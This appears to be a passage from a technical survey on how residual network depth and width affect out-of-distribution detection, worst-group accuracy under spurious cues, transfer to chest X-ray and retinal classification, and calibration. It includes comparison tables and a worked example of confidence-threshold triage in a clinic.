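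Both known remedies for high confidence far from the training data change the training or the set of classes rather than the network's size. Hein and colleagues propose a method similar to adversarial training. It starts from a point far from the data, searches nearby for the inputs on which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there. They report that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data while test error stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes as the input moves away from the data.

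Ordinary accuracy seems to be the best predictor of how well a classifier handles realistic unfamiliar images. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, studied how well classifiers recognise that an image belongs to none of the known classes. They found that this ability was highly correlated with accuracy on the known classes, across architectures and training losses and at ImageNet scale.

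Vaze and colleagues used a simple detector that scores an image by its highest logit instead of its highest probability. An image with logits of 2, 0 and 0 gets the same probabilities as one with logits of 12, 10 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The detector rates the second image as more familiar because its highest logit is larger. Vaze and colleagues brought this detector to the level of the best specialised methods on several benchmarks by training more accurate classifiers. When they improved the accuracy of the best existing method in the same way, it was only marginally better than the simple detector.

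Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested how well 525 published classifiers detect unfamiliar classes at several levels of difficulty. More accurate models detected them better, as did models whose confidence better separated correct predictions from mistakes. A group of vision transformers did best.

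Croce and colleagues' results for adversarially trained networks fit this correlation reasonably well. Networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations tend to lose the most clean accuracy, and they were also generally the worst at detection.

If the correlation holds within residual networks, widening or deepening one should improve detection when it improves accuracy. But a correlation across hundreds of published models cannot establish that the added layers or channels cause the better detection. Galil and colleagues also found that knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, consistently improved detection. Distillation can do this without changing the network's width or depth.

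## Medical images, minority groups and other high-stakes tests

A network with high average accuracy can still make most of its errors on one small group of people, and the accuracy that a larger network gains on ImageNet may not carry over to X-rays. In experiments with misleading cues, enlarging a residual network helped the group with the lowest accuracy under some training methods and harmed it under others. On medical images, small networks often do about as well as large ones.

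### A widened network and a misleading cue

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied datasets with a cue that usually accompanies the right class but does not determine it. In one of them, CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Blond women far outnumber blond men in the dataset, so gender is a misleading cue.

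Hair colour and gender divide the photographs into four groups. The smallest is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A network that called every man non-blond would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on such data, but it would misclassify every blond man. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero. Worst-group error is the corresponding error rate.

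A common remedy is to reweight the training loss so that every group counts equally. If p_g is the share of training images in an image's group, training minimises

average of (1/p_g) × L(θ, x, y)

A photograph of a blond man then gets a weight of about 117. Sagawa and colleagues trained a 10-layer residual network with this loss and varied the width of its first stage from 1 to 96 channels (a standard ResNet-18 has 64). The narrowest network could not fit the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

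A second dataset, Waterbirds, gave a similar result. Its images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the species, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues computed up to 10,000 random features from the outputs of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and fitted a logistic regression to them. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 features, and was at least 42.4% once the model fitted every training image. Because the ResNet-18 itself was not widened, only the CelebA experiment is direct evidence about the width of a residual network, and neither experiment varied depth.

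### Memorising the exceptions

The wide networks correctly classified the blond men in the training set but misclassified most of those in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the networks memorised the training examples, relying on details that do not recur in other images.

A network with enough capacity can fit the training set by relying on the misleading cue and memorising the exceptions. It can also rely on the genuine signal, here the hair itself, and memorise the images where that signal is too noisy. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends towards whichever solution needs less memorisation.

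One simulation has 3,000 training examples, and the cue agrees with the class in 90% of them. The cue has almost no noise, while the genuine signal alone points to the wrong class about 16% of the time. A model that relies on the cue has to memorise about 300 examples, compared with about 480 if it relies on the genuine signal. Large models relied on the cue, which required less memorisation, and their worst-group error was about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

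If the cue agrees with the class only half the time, a model that relies on it must memorise about 1,500 examples, so using the genuine signal requires less memorisation. In that simulation, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model.

A small model can't memorise all the exceptions, and reweighting increases the penalty for getting them wrong, so the model has to use the genuine signal. Reweighting affects a large model much less, because once the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 117 changes little. Logistic regression without regularisation even produces the same classifier with or without weights if the model can fit all the data.

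Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. The model's worst-group error is at least two thirds if it has enough capacity to memorise, but can stay below one quarter if it doesn't. However, the theorem applies only when the cue holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and the training set contains at least 100 exceptions, and therefore more than 200,000 examples. Neither image dataset meets these conditions, so the experiments are better evidence about images than the theorem.

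If memorisation is the cause, removing the majority examples that make the cue useful should remove the harm. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by discarding images at random until all four groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of CelebA.

| Training on CelebA | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | 1 channel in the first stage | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Reweighted | Wide enough to fit the training data | Below 11.3% | Above 60% |
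| Unweighted | 96 channels in the first stage | 4.6% | Above 50% |
| Groups of equal size | Wide enough to fit the training data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

When groups were of equal size, widening the network lowered both average and worst-group error. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the unweighted network, which has by far the lowest average error among the networks with exact figures but misclassifies more than half of its worst group.

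Regularising wide, reweighted networks with a weight decay 1,000 times the default lowered their worst-group error, although a small network still did best on CelebA. These experiments did not use data augmentation, which normally makes training images harder to memorise, so width may do less harm with a modern training recipe.

### Larger networks without reweighting

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained networks with the ordinary, unweighted loss because group labels are often unavailable. They varied depth from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 and, separately, width from a quarter of ResNet-18's channels to its standard width. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

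On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell as pretrained networks became deeper or wider. Pham and colleagues report that it was about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18. Size made almost no difference for pretrained networks on CelebA, or for networks trained from random weights on either dataset.

Reweighting explains most of the disagreement. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without it, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Reweighting greatly reduced this error only in small models, so the benefit was lost as models grew. Pham and colleagues did not use reweighting. Their networks were also large enough to fit nearly all of the training images, so their experiments leave out the small sizes at which reweighting works best.

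Pretraining explains why larger networks sometimes did better. A pretrained ResNet-152 has learned better features from ImageNet than a pretrained ResNet-18, and these may matter more than its added capacity. Architecture type seems to explain little, because both teams used residual networks and Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG networks.

These results do not show whether it is better to add depth or width, because no deeper network was compared with a wider one that had a similar number of parameters. ResNet-152 has about five times as many parameters as ResNet-18, while going from a quarter of the standard width to the full width multiplies the parameters by about 16.

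The finding that size does not hurt is also little evidence that these networks are good enough to use. Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA for unweighted training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, reached 84.6% and 88.3%. It requires group labels and strong regularisation, but it improved worst-group accuracy far more than any increase in size did. For people without group labels, Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models.

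Another option is to balance the classes, which requires only class labels. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on pretrained residual networks with and without class balancing. On Waterbirds, increasing network size improved worst-group accuracy much more when the classes were balanced. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but did not change the effect of size.

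The method of balancing matters too. LaBonte and colleagues trained a newer convolutional network, giving the smaller CelebA class more weight or sampling it more often. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, probably because the network overfitted the few blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' account predicts the same failure, since extra weight stops helping once a network has memorised the examples.

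Discarding images from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, and cutting their number by a factor of 3.3 removed most of the already rare images of landbirds on water. Enlarging models that fitted all their training data improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points with suitable balancing. With no balancing or the wrong kind, enlarging them did not help or did harm.

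In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks trained in the ordinary way still relied almost exclusively on simple cues such as the opacity of a watermark, and their accuracy on minority groups dropped steeply.

Pham and colleagues mention that some networks for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. These networks therefore do poorly on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom detection is most useful.

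### From ImageNet to medical images

Developers of medical classifiers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet and continue training it on medical images. ImageNet accuracy is an obvious basis for choosing the network. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also perform better on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The retinal task was to identify eyes with enough diabetic damage to need a specialist's attention.

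They compared ResNet-50 with much smaller plain networks of four or five convolutional layers, which they call CBR networks. The table gives results with pretraining. An ImageNet prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable ones. The last column averages the results for five chest conditions.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC, retina | Mean AUROC, chest X-rays |
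|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6M | 92.0% | 0.967 | 0.832 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5M | 77.5% | 0.962 | 0.843 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4M | 75.1% | 0.958 | 0.843 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1M | 73.5% | 0.958 | 0.835 |

CBR-Tiny, a network with a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters, did just as well on chest X-rays but worse on retinal images. Given one diseased and one healthy eye, ResNet-50 rated the healthy one as more likely to be diseased 3.3% of the time, and CBR-Tiny did so 4.2% of the time. Raghu and colleagues call these results comparable too, but the difference is not negligible, since repeated runs differed by much less.

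CBR-LargeT and CBR-LargeW have nearly equal parameter counts, and the T and W appear to stand for "tall" and "wide". The tall network was slightly better on the retinal images and no better on the X-rays. These networks have no shortcuts, so the results are only indirect evidence about residual networks.

When data was scarce, the benefit of a large network also depended on pretraining. Trained on 5,000 retinal photographs from random initial weights, ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.936 for both large CBR networks. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUROC to 0.946, but those of the CBR networks only to 0.939 and 0.937.

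Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021), in *CheXtransfer*, compared 16 architectures on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They averaged AUROC over five conditions and a "no finding" label. Their four pretrained residual networks differ mainly in depth:

| Network | Parameters | Mean AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7M | 0.862 | 0.847 to 0.875 |
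| ResNet-34 | 21.8M | 0.863 | 0.849 to 0.875 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 0.859 | 0.843 to 0.871 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5M | 0.863 | 0.848 to 0.876 |

Going from 18 to 101 layers lowers ImageNet error from about 30% to 23%, but it raised AUROC on these X-rays by only 0.001. Across all 16 pretrained architectures, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and X-ray performance was 0.06. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a difference of about half a point, but not one nearly as large as the difference on ImageNet.

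The number of parameters had a stronger correlation with X-ray performance, 0.56 with pretraining and 0.79 without. However, this mostly reflects differences between architecture families, since size made little difference within each family. Ke and colleagues also cut the final blocks off four pretrained networks, including ResNet-18. This made the networks about three times as parameter-efficient on average, with no statistically significant loss of performance.

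Results on chest X-rays and retinal photographs might not hold for other practical tasks, so *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 pretrained models on six such tasks, tuning the training settings for each model. The slopes below come from straight lines fitted to the models with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. A slope of 0.1 means that a ten-point gain in ImageNet accuracy goes with a one-point gain on the task.

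| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A slope near zero could mean that every model has reached the best possible score. This is probably true of the satellite images, where most models were more than 99% accurate, but not of diabetic eye disease. The measure for that task was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the clinicians' grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With larger images, more augmentation and extra training data, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winner of a public competition on the same data reached 0.936,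 so there was room to improve, but a hundred more layers did not help. Stronger augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03.

The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. On melanoma, classification accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy more closely than AUROC did. Proteins were the clearest exception among the tasks, although the correlation was weak. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger models may help most where there is much room for improvement.

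These results are compatible with the close relation between published classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images and their accuracy on shifted ones. Those classifiers were tested on new images of classes they had already been trained on. Here the networks had to learn new classes from new training data, and the data and augmentation may matter more than the networks' earlier performance.

### Calibration of medical classifiers

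Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were more overconfident on CIFAR-100, but this doesn't seem to hold reliably for medical images. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) measured ECE for BiT networks. For chest X-rays and mammograms, neither network size nor pretraining had much effect on calibration. For skin conditions, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated, but more pretraining data offset this.

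ECE differed far more between the three tasks than between the networks. The training targets and the loss seem to have affected it more than network size did. For skin conditions, the labels averaged several dermatologists' opinions, which trained the network to be less certain about cases where they disagreed. For mammograms, training used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network classifies confidently.

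Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of shape. ResNet-101, for example, has almost four times the parameters of ResNet-18 as well as more layers. *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (2021) includes a deeper, narrower network and a shallower, wider one. The deeper network, a ResNet-152 with twice the standard width and 233 million parameters, beat a ResNet-101 with three times the standard width and 382 million parameters by 1.6 points of accuracy on skin conditions and about 0.1 points of AUROC on chest X-rays. But the result can't be credited to depth, because the deeper network was pretrained on unlabelled images, including medical ones, while the wider one was pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs.

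### An example of triage

Suppose a clinic uses a network to check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. If the network's confidence is at least 0.9, the clinic accepts the answer, and otherwise a radiologist reviews the image.

The clinic can choose between two networks. Both were well calibrated at the hospital that supplied their training images, but the clinic has a different X-ray machine, which has made the larger network overconfident. On 1,000 of the clinic's images, they behave as follows:

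- The larger network has a confidence of 0.9996 on 700 images and gets 98% of them right. It has a confidence of 0.941 on the other 300 and gets 80% right.
- The smaller network has a confidence of 0.97 on 600 images and gets 97% of them right. It has a confidence of 0.80 on the other 400 and gets 80% right.

The larger network makes 74 mistakes in total and the smaller one makes 98. But the larger network's confidence is above 0.9 on every image, so no image goes to a radiologist and all 74 mistakes go unreviewed. The smaller network passes 600 images without review, and 18 of them are misclassified.

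To recalibrate the larger network, the clinic has radiologists label a sample of its own images and fits a temperature to them. The best temperature here is 2. With two classes, this replaces the odds of the predicted class with their square root. A confidence of 0.941, or odds of 16 to 1, becomes 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. A confidence of 0.9996 becomes 0.98.

| Network | Accuracy | Images passed without review | Mistakes among them |
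|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, before recalibration | 92.6% | 1,000 | 74 |
| Smaller | 90.2% | 600 | 18 |
| Larger, after recalibration | 92.6% | 700 | 14 |

After recalibration, the larger network passes fewer mistakes than the smaller one and leaves less work for the radiologists. A temperature fitted at the original hospital would not have helped, because the network was already well calibrated there. In this example, the clinic doesn't need a very precise estimate, because any temperature between about 1.3 and 3.5 gives the same counts. Real confidences are spread more evenly, so the counts would be more sensitive to the choice of temperature.

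Calibration matters so much here because the clinic uses a confidence threshold. If it instead sent the least confident 40% of images to a radiologist, the larger network would let through about 12 mistakes and the smaller one 18, with or without recalibration. As in Minderer and colleagues' comparison, the more accurate network does better when both abstain equally often. Reviewing a fixed share of images avoids the calibration problem, but the clinic then has to review that share even on days when nearly all the images are easy.

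Recalibration can't correct errors that are concentrated in one group. Suppose 50 of the 700 images that the larger network passes come from patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, and all 14 mistakes are among them. The network is right about only 72% of these patients, although its confidence is 0.98. It still looks perfectly calibrated over all 700 images. Neither a new temperature nor a higher threshold can separate these patients from the others, because the network assigns both groups the same confidence. The clinic would find the problem only by recording which patients had a drain and counting the mistakes in each group.
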